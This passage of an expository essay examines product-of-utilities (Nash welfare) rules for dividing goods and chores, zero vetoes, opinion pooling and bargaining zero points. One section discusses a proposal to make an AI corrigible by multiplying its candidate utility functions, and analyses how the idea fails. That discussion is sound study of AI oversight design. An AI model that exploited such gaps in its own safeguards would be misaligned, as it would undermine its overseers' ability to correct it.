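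Maximising the product of burdens works better for dividing the 10 hours of work. The product x(10 − x) is largest, at 25, when each person does 5 hours. This method works here only because the total is fixed, so nobody can raise the product by creating more work.

When people dislike different tasks, we can raise the product of their burdens by assigning the tasks badly. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with two people and two chores, in which each person finds one chore easy and strongly dislikes the other. Suppose Alice's burden is 1 for cooking and 10 for cleaning, and Bob's is 10 for cooking and 1 for cleaning. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 if each does the easy chore, but it rises to 10 × 10 = 100, the largest value possible, if each does the one they dislike.

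To prevent this, we have to maximise the product only over the Pareto frontier. Giving both people the chore they hate is not on the frontier, because swapping would help them both. Every division of the 10 hours is on the frontier, because one person can do less only if the other does more. The restriction therefore changes nothing in that case, and the answer is still 5 and 5.

### Mixtures of goods and burdens

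Groups often have to divide good and bad things together. An inheritance may include debts, and teachers may love some courses and dread others. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, worked out which product of utilities to use in such cases. They assume that people can split every item, that a bundle twice as large is worth twice as much (or is twice as bad), and that mixing two bundles is never worse than the average of the two. Zero is the utility of receiving nothing.

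They proved that every problem is of exactly one of three types:

| Type | What is possible | What the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Everyone who likes some share of the items can be above zero at once, with nobody below | The largest product of those people's utilities, with everyone else at zero |
| Null | Everyone can be at zero, but nobody can be above it unless somebody is below | Zero for everyone |
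| Negative | Every division leaves somebody below zero | Critical points of the product of burdens, on the part of the Pareto frontier where everyone is below zero |

A critical point generalises the idea of a maximum or minimum. A small move from one along a smooth frontier barely changes the product, as with 5 and 5 hours.

An example adapted from *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) shows how a problem changes from one type to another. Alice and Bob share one good item and one burden. The whole good is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the whole burden is worth −5 to Bob.

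- If the burden would cost Alice 2, the problem is positive. She takes all of the burden and three quarters of the good, which gives her 3 − 2 = 1 and Bob 0.25.
- If it would cost her 4, the problem is null. She takes everything, and both of them end up at zero.
- If it would cost her 5, the problem is negative. She takes all of the good and 90% of the burden, which gives her 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. Bob does the other 10% and also gets −0.5.

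None of these divisions makes one person better off and the other worse off. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that this always holds under their rule, and that the items either leave no one worse off or make everyone worse off. Minus signs therefore never cancel each other, because the rule never compares an outcome like D with one like A. Other reasonable rules lack this property. In the positive case above, for example, splitting both items equally would give Alice 1 and Bob −2.

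The proof depends on the items being divisible. If Alice is above zero and Bob is at zero but could gain from some share, she can give him a little of what she has so that both end up above zero. But the first sub-agent in D may have no way to pass on any of its 10 points. The three types are therefore a less complete guide for a fixed list of options, because every option may help some sub-agents and harm others.

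The case for these products comes from competitive equilibrium, an economic idea about using prices to divide things fairly. In this model, everyone receives the same amount of pretend money and each good has a price. People buy the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and the prices are set so that the purchases exactly use up the goods. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because everyone had enough money to buy it. Under the conditions above, the resulting divisions are the ones that maximise the product of utilities.

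With burdens, the prices become wages. Each task has a rate of pay, everyone must earn the same amount, and people choose the tasks that let them earn it with the least effort or discomfort. If Alice and Bob divide 10 hours of identical work, every hour pays the same, so each must do 5 hours. A person who does nothing earns nothing, so giving all the work to one person cannot be a competitive equilibrium, even though the other person's burden of zero makes the product of burdens as small as possible.

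A drawback of this fairness is that some strong feelings have no effect. Bob takes none of the burden in the positive case, so the division would be the same if he scored the burden at −500 instead of −5. Bogomolnaia and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since people gain nothing by exaggerating how much they dislike something they wouldn't receive anyway.

### Several answers to one problem

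In a positive problem, each person's utility is the same in every competitive division. Negative problems often have several competitive outcomes, each with different utilities. An example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues with six people and five burdens has 31, and one person's burden is twice as large in some of them as in others.

The cooking and cleaning example has three. In the first, Alice cooks, Bob cleans, and both have a burden of 1. In the second, Alice does all of the cooking and 45% of the cleaning, so her burden is 5.5 and Bob's is 0.55. The third is the mirror image of the second. Nobody is envious in any of them. Even in the second, Alice would still have a burden of 5.5 if she did Bob's share of the cleaning instead of her own chores. But Chaudhury and colleagues regard the first as clearly the fairest, and that seems right. Alice's burden in the second is exactly what she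 would have if they split both chores equally, so Bob gets all the benefit of departing from an equal split.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the competitive division with the largest product of burdens, although they offer no ethical argument for it. In this example, the product is 1 for the first division and about 3 for each of the other two, so their rule selects one of the lopsided divisions and leaves us to decide whether Alice or Bob does the extra work. If we instead measured each person's gain over an equal split of both chores, the product would be 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, for the first division and zero for the other two. The ordinary product rule, with its zero at the equal split, would then choose the first division, which is the fairest.

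Dividing burdens also raises problems that no formula can avoid. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that when at least four people share at least two burdens, no rule that always gives a single answer can be efficient, envy-free and continuous all at once. So under any efficient and envy-free rule of this kind, a tiny change in how much someone dislikes a task can greatly change who does what.

Reducing the total amount of work can also make someone worse off. Suppose that in the cooking and cleaning example the hated chore is a burden of 4 instead of 10, and that each person starts with the easy chore and a burden of 1. Then the amount of cooking falls to a ninth. An equal split of the remaining work would give Bob a burden of ½ × (4/9 + 1) = 13/18. If nobody may be worse off than under an equal split, Bob can do at most 13/18 of the cleaning. Alice has to do at least 5/18 of it, so her burden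 rises from 1 to at least 4 × 5/18 = 10/9. Bogomolnaia and colleagues used this kind of example to show that no efficient rule with a single answer can guarantee both that nobody is worse off than under an equal split and that less work never hurts anyone. When people with additive utilities divide goods, the competitive rule meets both conditions.

A competitive division of burdens is also hard to compute. The usual method repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the product of the burdens fastest. Boodaghians, Chaudhury and Mehta (2021), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms to Find an Approximate Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, point out that this method tends to end at zero. A product is most sensitive to its smallest factor, so the method keeps shrinking the smallest burden. They call outcomes with a zero burden "economically meaningless" because nothing guarantees that they are fair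 or efficient. Their algorithm instead approaches the attainable outcomes from outside, raising the product at each step, and finds an approximately competitive division in a reasonable time.

Finding an exact answer is probably impractical for large problems. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*, and Kroer, Mehta and Nan (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*, independently proved that it is as hard as any problem in a class called CLS, for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even when each person's burden is a simple sum over the chores. For goods, fast exact algorithms have existed for years. Kroer and colleagues also found a fast algorithm for one special case, in which everyone's dislikes combine the same two factors, such as how tiring and how boring a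 chore is, in different proportions.

### When everyone must take a full share

The frontier-restricted product works less well if people can't choose how much they take. Garg and colleagues study matching markets, in which there are as many items as people and everyone receives exactly one unit in total. The unit can be a single item or a lottery over several. Examples include assigning students to courses and doctors to hospitals.

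Negative scores seem easy to remove in this setting. Since everyone receives one unit, adding 100 to all of Alice's scores adds 100 to the value of every share she could get. Her preferences don't change, so a division that was efficient and free of envy before the shift still is.

But finding such a division exactly is computationally hard, which is why researchers turned to the product rule. For goods, it quickly finds a division in which nobody values another person's share at more than twice their own. Shifting negative scores upwards until they are positive makes that guarantee useless. To see why, suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and we add 100 to each. Every share is now worth between 100 and 101, so nobody can value another's share at more than 1.01 times their own, even if one person received their favourite item and another the item they hate.

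Garg and colleagues also tried maximising the product of burdens over the Pareto frontier. In their example, the first chore is a burden of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, and the second is a burden of 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob. If Alice does the second chore with probability t, her expected burden is 1 + t and Bob's is 1 − t. Every value of t is on the frontier, because changing t always helps one person and hurts the other. The product is 1 − t², which is largest at t = 0, so Alice always gets the first chore and Bob the second. Bob's burden is 1 but would be 0 in Alice's place, so no finite ratio can express how much better her share is for him.

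Tossing a coin for the chores would remove the envy, since both people would then have the same lottery. The product rule excludes the coin toss because it would raise Alice's burden to 1.5 and lower Bob's to 0.5. But Alice's burden can't fall below 1, and the product includes this unavoidable part as if it were a sacrifice. Unlike in the earlier setting, she can't compare her share with doing nothing. Garg and colleagues leave open whether any fast algorithm can find approximately fair and efficient divisions of chores in these markets.

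### Helping the worst-off first

The two-stage rule for goods does not work for mixed items, because it can give as many people as possible a positive score by giving one person all the burdens. Cousins, Viswanathan and Zick (2023), in *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular*, write that Nash welfare "loses its meaning" when utilities can be negative, and they call leximin "a natural substitute". Leximin makes the lowest score as high as possible, then breaks ties by doing the same for the second-lowest score, and so on.

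To apply it to our four options, we list each option's scores from lowest to highest:

| Option | Scores in order | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| B | 0, 10, 10 | 2 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
| D | −3, −3, 10 | 4 |

Under leximin, B and C tie on the lowest score, and B ranks higher because its second-lowest score is higher. D comes last because leximin never multiplies two losses together. A negative score also doesn't reverse the ranking, so (10, 10, −1) beats (1, 1, −1). Adding the same constant to everyone's scores doesn't change the order, so we can use leximin without knowing where gains end and losses begin. In the cooking and cleaning example, leximin gives each person their easy chore.

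Leximin doesn't remove all envy, however. In the matching market where Alice's burden is 1 + t and Bob's is 1 − t, she is always at least as badly off as he is, so leximin also chooses t = 0 and leaves Bob envying her. Giving the worst-off complete priority can also mean forgoing very large gains for others. Leximin ranks A above (1000, 1000, 3.9) because 4 is more than 3.9, and no gain for the first two sub-agents could change this. The product rule would choose (1000, 1000, 3.9) by a wide margin. A sub-agent can therefore block an option under leximin without scoring it at zero, just by being slightly worse off there than anyone is in the alternative.

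It can also be hard to compute when people cannot split the items. Cousins and colleagues found a fast algorithm for problems in which each item adds −1, 0 or some fixed positive whole number to a person's utility. If the positive number can be a fraction, the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast algorithm that solves every case.

Leximin's biggest drawback is that it compares one person's score directly with another's, so its result depends on the units each score is measured in. Suppose Alice and Bob again have 10 hours of work to share, and Bob claims that each hour is twice as bad for him as for her. Leximin equalises the burdens they report, so Alice does 6 hours and 40 minutes and Bob does 3 hours and 20 minutes. If Alice does x hours, the product of the burdens is 2x(10 − x), which is still largest at 5 hours each.

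## When should one sub-agent be able to veto, and who sets its zero?

For some goals, a zero veto gives the right answer. Suppose you have one chance to complete a two-piece puzzle, and an incomplete puzzle is worth nothing. Each piece has its own sub-agent, which scores a plan by the probability that the plan finds that piece. If the two searches are independent, the probability of completing the puzzle is the product of the two scores.

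A plan with chances of 0.9 and 0.2 completes the puzzle 18% of the time, and one with chances of 0.5 and 0.5 completes it 25% of the time. The product rule ranks these plans correctly, but the sum rule puts the worse one ahead, by 1.1 to 1. The tie between options B and C also makes sense here, because chances of 0.9 and 0 are no better than chances of 0.1 and 0 when neither plan can succeed. Multiplying is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in this case, because the product is the expected utility of someone with a single goal, worth 1 if they achieve it and 0 if they don't.

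Multiplying the chances of finding each piece gives the chance of finding both only if the searches are independent. If both pieces are in the same box and you have a 50% chance of finding it, your chance of success is 50%, although the product is 25%. If the pieces are in different rooms and you have time to search only one, chosen by a coin toss, the product is again 25%, but you cannot find both. The veto doesn't require independence, because you can never be more likely to find both pieces than to find the harder one to find. If you have no chance of finding one piece, you have no chance of completing the puzzle.

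Unequal weights arise naturally when people measure volume, though it is hard to see what they would mean for a puzzle. Suppose two people are searching a cube. One decides how much of its length to cover, and the other how much of its breadth and height. If they cover 0.4 of the length and 0.81 of the cross-section, they search 0.4 × 0.81 = 32.4% of the cube. The second person's coverage has a geometric mean of 0.9 across two dimensions, so the total is 0.4 × 0.9². Its cube root is the weighted geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.9, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

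Few goals are as strict as the puzzle. If you could search again tomorrow, finding one piece today would be worth something, and the tie at zero would be wrong. To decide whether a part should have a veto, we can ask whether the rest would still be worth having without it. A hospital can reasonably reject a surgeon who scores zero for surgical skill, whatever her other scores, but not one who scores zero for handwriting.

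### Consent

Between people, the main argument for a veto is consent. If zero is what each party gets without an agreement, as in Nash's theory, a party with a negative score would do better to walk away. Excluding options with negative scores ensures that no agreement leaves anyone worse off than they would be without one.

This justifies a veto for negative scores, but less clearly for a score of exactly zero. The third party loses nothing by agreeing to B (10, 10, 0), and can complain only about getting no share of the gains. Yet the product rule ranks B equal to no agreement. If the parties can pay each other, the first two can easily fix this by giving the third 0.1 each, which makes the scores (9.9, 9.9, 0.2) and the product about 19.6. The product is largest if all three share the 20 points equally, so the veto gives the third party a share of the gains as well as protection from loss.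 If payments are impossible, the veto may only deprive the other two of 10 points each.

Not every decision needs everyone's consent. A doctor who wants to publish a patient's records needs the patient's permission. A government that wants to build a railway needs broad support, but usually not the agreement of every landowner. Alice needs nobody's permission to change her hairstyle, even if Bob hates the new one. If we include Bob's utility in the product and set its zero at Alice's current hairstyle, we let him veto any change he dislikes. So before multiplying utilities, we have to decide whose consent each decision needs.

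### Could a veto make an AI cautious?

In an online AI safety discussion about corrigibility, which means that an AI does not resist when people correct it or shut it down, one participant tentatively suggested using the zero veto to make an AI more careful. One older idea was to leave the AI uncertain about which goals to pursue, in the hope that it would avoid drastic actions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that this doesn't work if the AI maximises expected utility. The average of several utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, is just another utility function, and the AI would pursue it as single-mindedly as any other.

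The participant suggested multiplying the candidate utility functions instead of averaging them. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to one candidate goal and 0.1 to another. It can work carefully and score 60 on both goals, or wreck the second goal and score 100 on the first and 0 on the second. The weighted averages are 60 and 90, so an AI that maximises the average wrecks the second goal. The weighted products are 60 and 0, so an AI that maximises the product works carefully. The participant called this a very quick thought that might rest on a misunderstanding, and it does have problems.

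The most serious problem arises if one candidate is always at zero. Suppose the AI assigns a small probability to the goal that no animal should ever have suffered. No action can achieve this now, so every action has a product of zero. The rule was meant to protect every candidate, but it now scores careful work the same as wrecking all the other goals. The same thing happens if an accident permanently ruins a candidate that the AI could once satisfy.

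The veto also gives little protection against risky actions. Suppose an action has a 98% chance of leading to (100, 0) and a 2% chance of leading to (60, 60). The expected scores are 99.2 and 1.2, and their weighted product is about 63.8, more than the 60 for careful work. So the AI would refuse an action that was certain to wreck the second goal, but accept one with a 98% chance of wrecking it. With equal weights it would refuse both, since the product for the risky action would be only about 11. Real actions rarely have certain results, so an unlikely goal is protected mainly by its weight, which is small because the goal is unlikely. Multiplying over the possible outcomes as well would rule out the risky action, but then any action with a tiny chance of ruining a goal would be worth zero.

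The effect of the rule also depends on what zero means. If zero is what would happen if the AI did nothing, the AI acts only when doing so advances every candidate goal, which may be the caution people want. But with enough candidates, some will conflict. If one goal is more farmland and another is more forest, clearing a wood advances the first and sets back the second. The AI might then never act. Without a check for negative scores, it might do something worse and set back two goals at once, because two negative scores can make the product positive.

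### One expert's zero

If one person, Bob, is impossible to satisfy and gives every option a zero, all the options tie, and the group can't even tell which one he would mind least. Someone who is merely hard to please doesn't cause this problem, because shrinking all of one person's scores by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. A careless zero can also do damage, as when a member of a hiring panel leaves a box empty or uses a zero to mean "the weakest of these candidates" when the rule treats it as "unacceptable".

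Statisticians face the same problem when they combine several experts' probabilities for an event. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed what was already a large subject and included an annotated bibliography.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists, Anya, Bon and Carys, who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The ordinary average is 50%. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the three probabilities that polio will be gone, does the same for the three probabilities that it won't, and scales the two results to add up to 100%. This gives about 49%, close to the ordinary average, but the two methods would no longer nearly agree if Anya's probability were close to zero.

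| Anya's probability | Ordinary average | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 49% |
| 1% | 44% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 13% |
| 0% | 43% | 0% |

If Anya says 0%, the geometric result is 0% even if Bon and Carys are both 99.9% sure that she is wrong. If one expert is certain that polio will be gone and another is certain that it won't, there is no result, because both possibilities have a geometric mean of zero and no scaling can make two zeros add up to 100%. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore defines geometric pooling only for experts who give every possibility a probability above zero.

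Someone might want to pool opinions geometrically because, when all the experts learn the same new fact, the result is the same whether they revise their probabilities before or after pooling. Learning the fact multiplies each expert's probability for a possibility by a factor L, which measures how strongly the fact supports that possibility, and the results are then rescaled. Since the experts' weights add up to 1, the weighted geometric mean is also multiplied by L. With ordinary averages, the order can matter, so someone who controls when the experts learn a fact could influence their joint opinion.

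Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the order should always be irrelevant. In their example, Daniel and Fang are at a horse race. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably didn't. They are equally expert, so their opinions begin with equal weight. Then they read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel's forecast was better, so it seems natural to give him more weight. Geometric pooling with fixed weights does not allow this.

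Whether one expert's zero should overrule the others depends on how she arrived at it. Dietrich and List distinguish experts who share all their information from experts who each have private information. For the second group, they recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root. If three experts started with no view either way and each reached 90% from separate evidence, the group should be more confident than any one of them. The product for the event is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the product against it is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the pooled probability is 0.729/0.730, or about 99.9%.

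A doctor whose private test has conclusively ruled out a disease should be able to overrule her colleagues, because they would also score it zero if they had seen the result. But if they have all seen the same test, her zero shows only that she interprets it differently. She may just be overconfident, and an overconfident zero cancels the other scores in the same way as a well-founded one.

Asking experts to avoid probabilities of zero is reasonable, because they are rarely entitled to complete certainty. This remedy works less well for utilities, because someone can give an option a utility of zero without being overconfident. The option may really leave them at their zero point, so we need to know what that point is.

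### Three zeros for one river

Suppose Alice has a factory upstream of Bob's fishery. Polluting the river would earn her 60 dollars and cost him 100. They value money linearly and can pay each other, and a clean river with no payments leaves both at 0 dollars. The product rule gives each person their own zero point plus half of what remains after subtracting both zero points from the total.

| Zero point | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Agreement |
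|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, so Alice pollutes | 60 | −100 | Clean river, Bob pays Alice 80 |
| Bob's right to clean water | 0 | 0 | Clean river, no payment |
| Complete destruction of the river | −100 | −400 | Clean river, Bob pays Alice 150 |

The river stays clean in all three cases because Bob would lose more from pollution than Alice would gain. The zero point determines only who pays and how much. If Alice instead stood to gain 100 dollars and Bob to lose 60, she would pollute the river whether or not Bob had a right to clean water. If he had that right, she would pay him 80 dollars, leaving each of them 20 dollars better off than with a clean river. Otherwise she would pay him nothing.

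The disagreement point gives both people a reason to accept the agreement, because Bob really would face pollution if the talks failed. But it can also reward threats. Suppose Alice could install dirtier machinery that would cost Bob 120 dollars instead of 100 and still earn her 60. Bob would then have to pay her 90 dollars instead of 80 to keep the river clean, even though she would never run the machinery.

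A legal right to clean water removes this incentive because a court or legislature then sets Bob's zero, and the negotiators have to accept it whatever Alice threatens to do. This seems the best choice for pollution, but only because most people already agree that a factory owner should not profit from threatening to poison a river. The product rule doesn't determine which rights people should have.

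The table's third zero point follows Nakamura and Kaneko, who measured from a state that is among the worst for everyone. Its main advantage is that nobody can fall below it, so scores are never negative. Ordinary options are also well above it for everyone, so the veto almost disappears, but so does the protection that consent provides. Bob pays 150 dollars to prevent pollution that would have cost him 100, so he would do better to refuse. He pays this much because destroying the river, which nobody has proposed, would hurt him more than it would hurt Alice.

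### Measuring from the ideal

We can also measure utility down from the best result each party could hope for. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff describes a negotiation in which his company and a partner 2,000 times its size had to divide a saving of 5 million dollars. The partner asked for 4 million because money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain as much satisfaction as the smaller company. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up 4 million.

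The partner compared what each side would gain over having no deal, and Nalebuff's side compared what each would sacrifice relative to getting everything. When both sides value money linearly, Nash's conditions lead to an equal split either way. In other cases, the two comparisons can lead to different splits. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, and Abe wants only two thirds. If they measure gains from having nothing, Nash's solution gives each of them half. If they apply the same conditions to sacrifices, Abe gets one third and Bea gets two thirds, so each receives a third of a serving less than they wanted.

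Experiments do not show that people consistently prefer one perspective. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which pairs divided tokens that were worth more to one person than to the other, and the results were closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. But in one game from a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, eight of the nine reported agreements were at or near equal gains. These experiments are small, but they do not support the idea that everyone naturally measures from the disagreement point.

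### Claiming a better fallback

Even if everyone agrees to measure from the disagreement point, they may not be honest about it. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 dollars and will get nothing if they fail to agree. The product rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose Alice claims that she has a fallback worth d dollars, and Bob truthfully says that he has none. If her share is x, the rule maximises

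(x − d)(100 − x).

The two factors add up to 100 − d, so their product is largest when they are equal. Alice therefore gets

x = d + (100 − d)/2 = 50 + d/2.

If she claims a fallback of 40 dollars, she gets 70. Each extra dollar that she claims brings her 50 cents.

If Bob exaggerates too, Alice gets 50 + (d_A − d_B)/2, where d_A and d_B are the two claims. Equal exaggerations therefore cancel out, as long as the claims don't add up to more than 100. If both claim 60, no split gives each of them at least what they say they could get elsewhere. Under a rule that excludes negative gains, they would make no deal and both get nothing, although no split would have left either of them worse off.

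Without that check, the formula selects 50 dollars each, because (50 − 60)(50 − 60) = (−10)(−10) = 100 is the largest product available. Honest claims would have produced the same split, but here it comes from multiplying two supposed losses, which can't be relied on to give fair results. If Alice raises her claim to 160 while Bob stays at 60, the largest product is (100 − 160)(0 − 60) = 3,600, and she gets all the money.

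Excluding negative gains makes exaggeration risky, but it can still be profitable. If Alice expects Bob to be honest, she can claim 98 dollars and get 99. If she expects him to claim 60, her best claim is just under 40, which gets her about 40. So the advantage goes to whoever can first make a high claim that the other believes.

This matters more when nobody can check the claims. A job applicant can show an employer a written offer from another company. But if a member of a hiring panel says that any candidate below 6 out of 10 is as bad as leaving the post empty, nobody can prove her wrong. The organiser could set the zero point for everyone, for instance by publishing a minimum score in advance, but this would shift some of the power to manipulate the result from the parties to the organiser.

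### Is the zero arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that preferences have no true zero, so even an honest party has no zero to report. In *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) compares a preference scale to a road without kilometre markers. We can say that one stretch of the road is twice as long as another, but not that one place is twice as far along as another, because the road has no starting point. He argues that, in the same way, only differences between preference scores and the ratios of those differences are meaningful, and concludes that multiplying the scores is not.

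His example has four designs and three criteria, with weights of 0.4 for functionality, 0.1 for footprint (the space a design takes up) and 0.5 for costs. A higher score is better on every criterion.

| Design | Functionality | Footprint | Costs | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 68 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 42 |
| 4 | 95 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A zero on this scale means only that a design is the worst of the four on that criterion, not that it is useless or unacceptable. Design 3 wins because it is the only one that isn't the worst at anything, and the other three tie at zero. If we added a fifth design that was worse than the others on every criterion and rescaled the scores, it would get all the zeros, and the other four would have positive totals although nothing about them had changed.

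The objection to multiplying these scores is convincing. Wolfert also criticises the ordinary weighted mean, which gives all four designs exactly 44 and can produce a different winner if someone rescales one criterion. He recommends first standardising the scores by subtracting each criterion's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. He then ranks the designs by the weighted sum of the standardised scores. In this example, his method selects design 2, which had a zero for functionality.

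He claims that this is the only valid way to combine preferences, but his method also depends on an arbitrary choice, namely which bad options are on the list. In another of his examples, an analyst is choosing between two jobs. Job A scores 15 for growth opportunities and pays 50,000 euros, and job B scores 20 and pays 45,000. With weights of 0.6 for growth and 0.4 for salary, his method selects job B. Suppose we add a job that is worse than both, scoring 5 for growth and paying 44,000 euros. This changes the averages and standard deviations used to standardise the scores, and job A now wins by 0.72 to 0.44.

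Wolfert's objection to the product rule has a good answer in bargaining. Nalebuff points out that the disagreement point is always a possible outcome, because negotiations can fail, while the parties usually can't all get their ideal results at once. So the zero corresponds to something that could really happen. Nalebuff still thinks that people can judge fairness from either perspective, so this doesn't prove that gains are the right thing to measure.

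This is enough to make the multiplication meaningful. Suppose Bob's utility is u(X) for one agreement, u(Y) for another and d for no agreement. To compare the two agreements, the product rule uses only the ratio

(u(X) − d) / (u(Y) − d)

for Bob and the corresponding ratio for each of the other parties. If Bob adds 100 to all his utilities, d also rises by 100 and the ratio stays the same. It is a ratio of differences, which is exactly the kind of quantity that Wolfert accepts. His objection therefore applies to people who multiply raw scores, but not to people who first subtract the value of a real disagreement point.

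However, this answer works only if there is a disagreement point to subtract. Alice and Bob have one because each can walk away from the negotiation. A building's footprint and its cost don't have one, and neither do one person's wishes to work and to rest, because they can't be separated. In such cases, somebody has to decide what level of each counts as zero, and a different decision may produce a different winner.

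## What can be done when every option leaves someone at zero?

A group that has agreed on its zero points may still find that every option leaves someone at zero. If the only options are B (10, 10, 0) and C (1, 1, 0), both products are zero, so the product rule can't choose between them. The group can keep multiplying if it adds a way to rank options that contain zeros. It can also use lotteries or payments to create a new option that leaves nobody at zero.

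### The two-stage rule

The usual way to rank options with zeros comes from *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, by Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues. They study goods that people cannot split, such as furniture or jewellery. When no allocation gives everyone a positive utility, their rule first finds a largest group of people who can all receive something of value at once. It then maximises the product of utilities within that group, and everyone else gets nothing.

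For a fixed list of options, we can choose the one with the most positive scores and break ties by multiplying those scores. B and C have two positive scores each, with products of 100 and 1, so B wins. If A (4, 4, 4) is available, it beats both because it has three positive scores. If someone gives every option a zero, the other people's scores decide, whereas multiplying all the scores would make every option tie.

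The first stage is easy to compute. A person needs only one good they value to have a positive utility, so a computer can match as many people as possible with one such good each. The second stage is hard in general, but a program by Caragiannis and colleagues could handle 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. The program adds the logarithms of people's utilities, and the first stage ensures that it never has to take the logarithm of zero.

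Spliddit, a not-for-profit website where people divide goods by spreading 1,000 points among them, adopted the rule in May 2016. A user who was sharing an inheritance with his brothers had complained about the previous method. In a test with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to everyone, that method gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. The product of their utilities was 600 × 200 × 200, or 24 million. The new rule gives two people two goods each and the third person one, which raises the product to 32 million.

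### What the rule guarantees

When each person's utility is the sum of the values of their goods, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that their rule leaves no Pareto improvement possible. They also proved that, in this case, if one person envies another, removing a single good from the other's bundle would end the envy.

The first guarantee is simple to prove. A Pareto improvement would still leave everyone in the group with something of value. If it also helped someone outside the group, the group would not have been the largest possible. If it helped only members, it would raise the product of their utilities, which is already at its maximum.

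For the second guarantee, suppose Alice has two of six identical coins and Bob has four. She would still envy him even if he lost one. But giving her one of his coins raises the product from 2 × 4 = 8 to 3 × 3 = 9, so the rule would not choose the original division.

The same argument works when the goods differ. Suppose Alice values her own goods at a and Bob's goods at b. Among Bob's goods that she values, we pick the one whose loss would reduce Bob's utility least relative to what she would gain, and call its value to her g. Losing it reduces Bob's utility by at most a fraction g/b. If Alice would envy him even without it, then b is greater than a + g, so Bob keeps more than a/(a + g) of his utility. Giving the good to Alice multiplies her utility by (a + g)/a. The two factors multiply to more than 1, so moving the good raises the product of their utilities.

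Suppose Carol gets nothing and would still envy Alice no matter which single good Alice lost. Alice can keep one good that she values, and Carol must value something else in Alice's bundle, because she would envy Alice even without that good. Giving Carol that other good would leave both of them above zero, so the group could have been larger.

This second guarantee may be little comfort to Carol. If a house is the only thing to share, Alice can have it and Carol can have nothing, since removing the house would remove the envy. Another result gives Carol a better reason to accept. Suppose she could divide the goods into as many bundles as there are people, but had to take the worst one. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that anyone who gets nothing under their rule could not have secured anything this way either. To put something she values in every bundle, Carol would have to value at least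 as many goods as there are people. If she had received none of them, someone else would have at least two and could spare her one.

In a group of three, everyone gets at least half of what they could secure by dividing the goods into three bundles and taking the worst one. For n people, the guaranteed fraction is 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)), which shrinks as the group grows. But in more than 95% of 1,281 real problems from Spliddit, everyone got the full amount.

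Among rules that maximise some function of people's utilities, only the product always limits envy to one good. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) cites this as a known result and proves that the product is still the only such rule when the limit is raised to any fixed number of goods, such as ten.

Not all researchers use the two-stage rule. *The Cost of EFX* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2026) follows the convention that a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. When there are fewer goods than people, somebody always gets nothing, so under this convention every allocation maximises the product, including one that gives everything to one person. A claim that an allocation "maximises Nash welfare" may therefore mean very little unless we know how the paper treats zeros.

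### Zeros as vanishingly small numbers

The two-stage rule may look like an arbitrary patch, but we can derive it from multiplication. Suppose an option has k zeros and the product of its positive scores is P. If we replace each zero with a tiny positive number ε, the total is P × ε^k. The ratio between the totals of two options is then

(P₁/P₂) × ε^(k₁ − k₂).

If the first option has fewer zeros, the exponent is negative, so the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks and the first option wins however small P₁ is. For example, C has a total of ε and (1000, 0, 0) has a total of 1000ε², so C wins once ε is below 0.001. If both options have the same number of zeros, ε cancels and the option with the larger product of positive scores wins.

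With unequal weights, the exponent of ε is the combined weight of the sub-agents at zero. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An option that leaves only the first sub-agent at zero has a factor of ε^0.6, while one that leaves both of the others at zero has a factor of ε^0.4. When ε is small enough, the option with two zeros has the larger product. So a group that uses weights has to decide whether its first stage should count sub-agents or add up their weights.

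When one person faces a gamble, the exponents are probabilities, so under the same limit the best option is the one with the lowest probability of zero, and the product is used only to break ties. The tie-breaker matters more for groups, because two options often leave the same number of people at zero.

The limit is strict for gambles. Suppose one action scores 1 with a probability of 99%, another scores 1,000 with a probability of 98.9%, and both score zero otherwise. In the limit, the first action is better. With a fixed ε, the second would be better unless ε was below 10⁻²⁹⁶⁷.

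### A veto that remains

The two-stage rule ranks options that contain zeros, but it does not weaken the veto. An option scoring (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) still ranks above B (10, 10, 0), because it has three positive scores and B has two.

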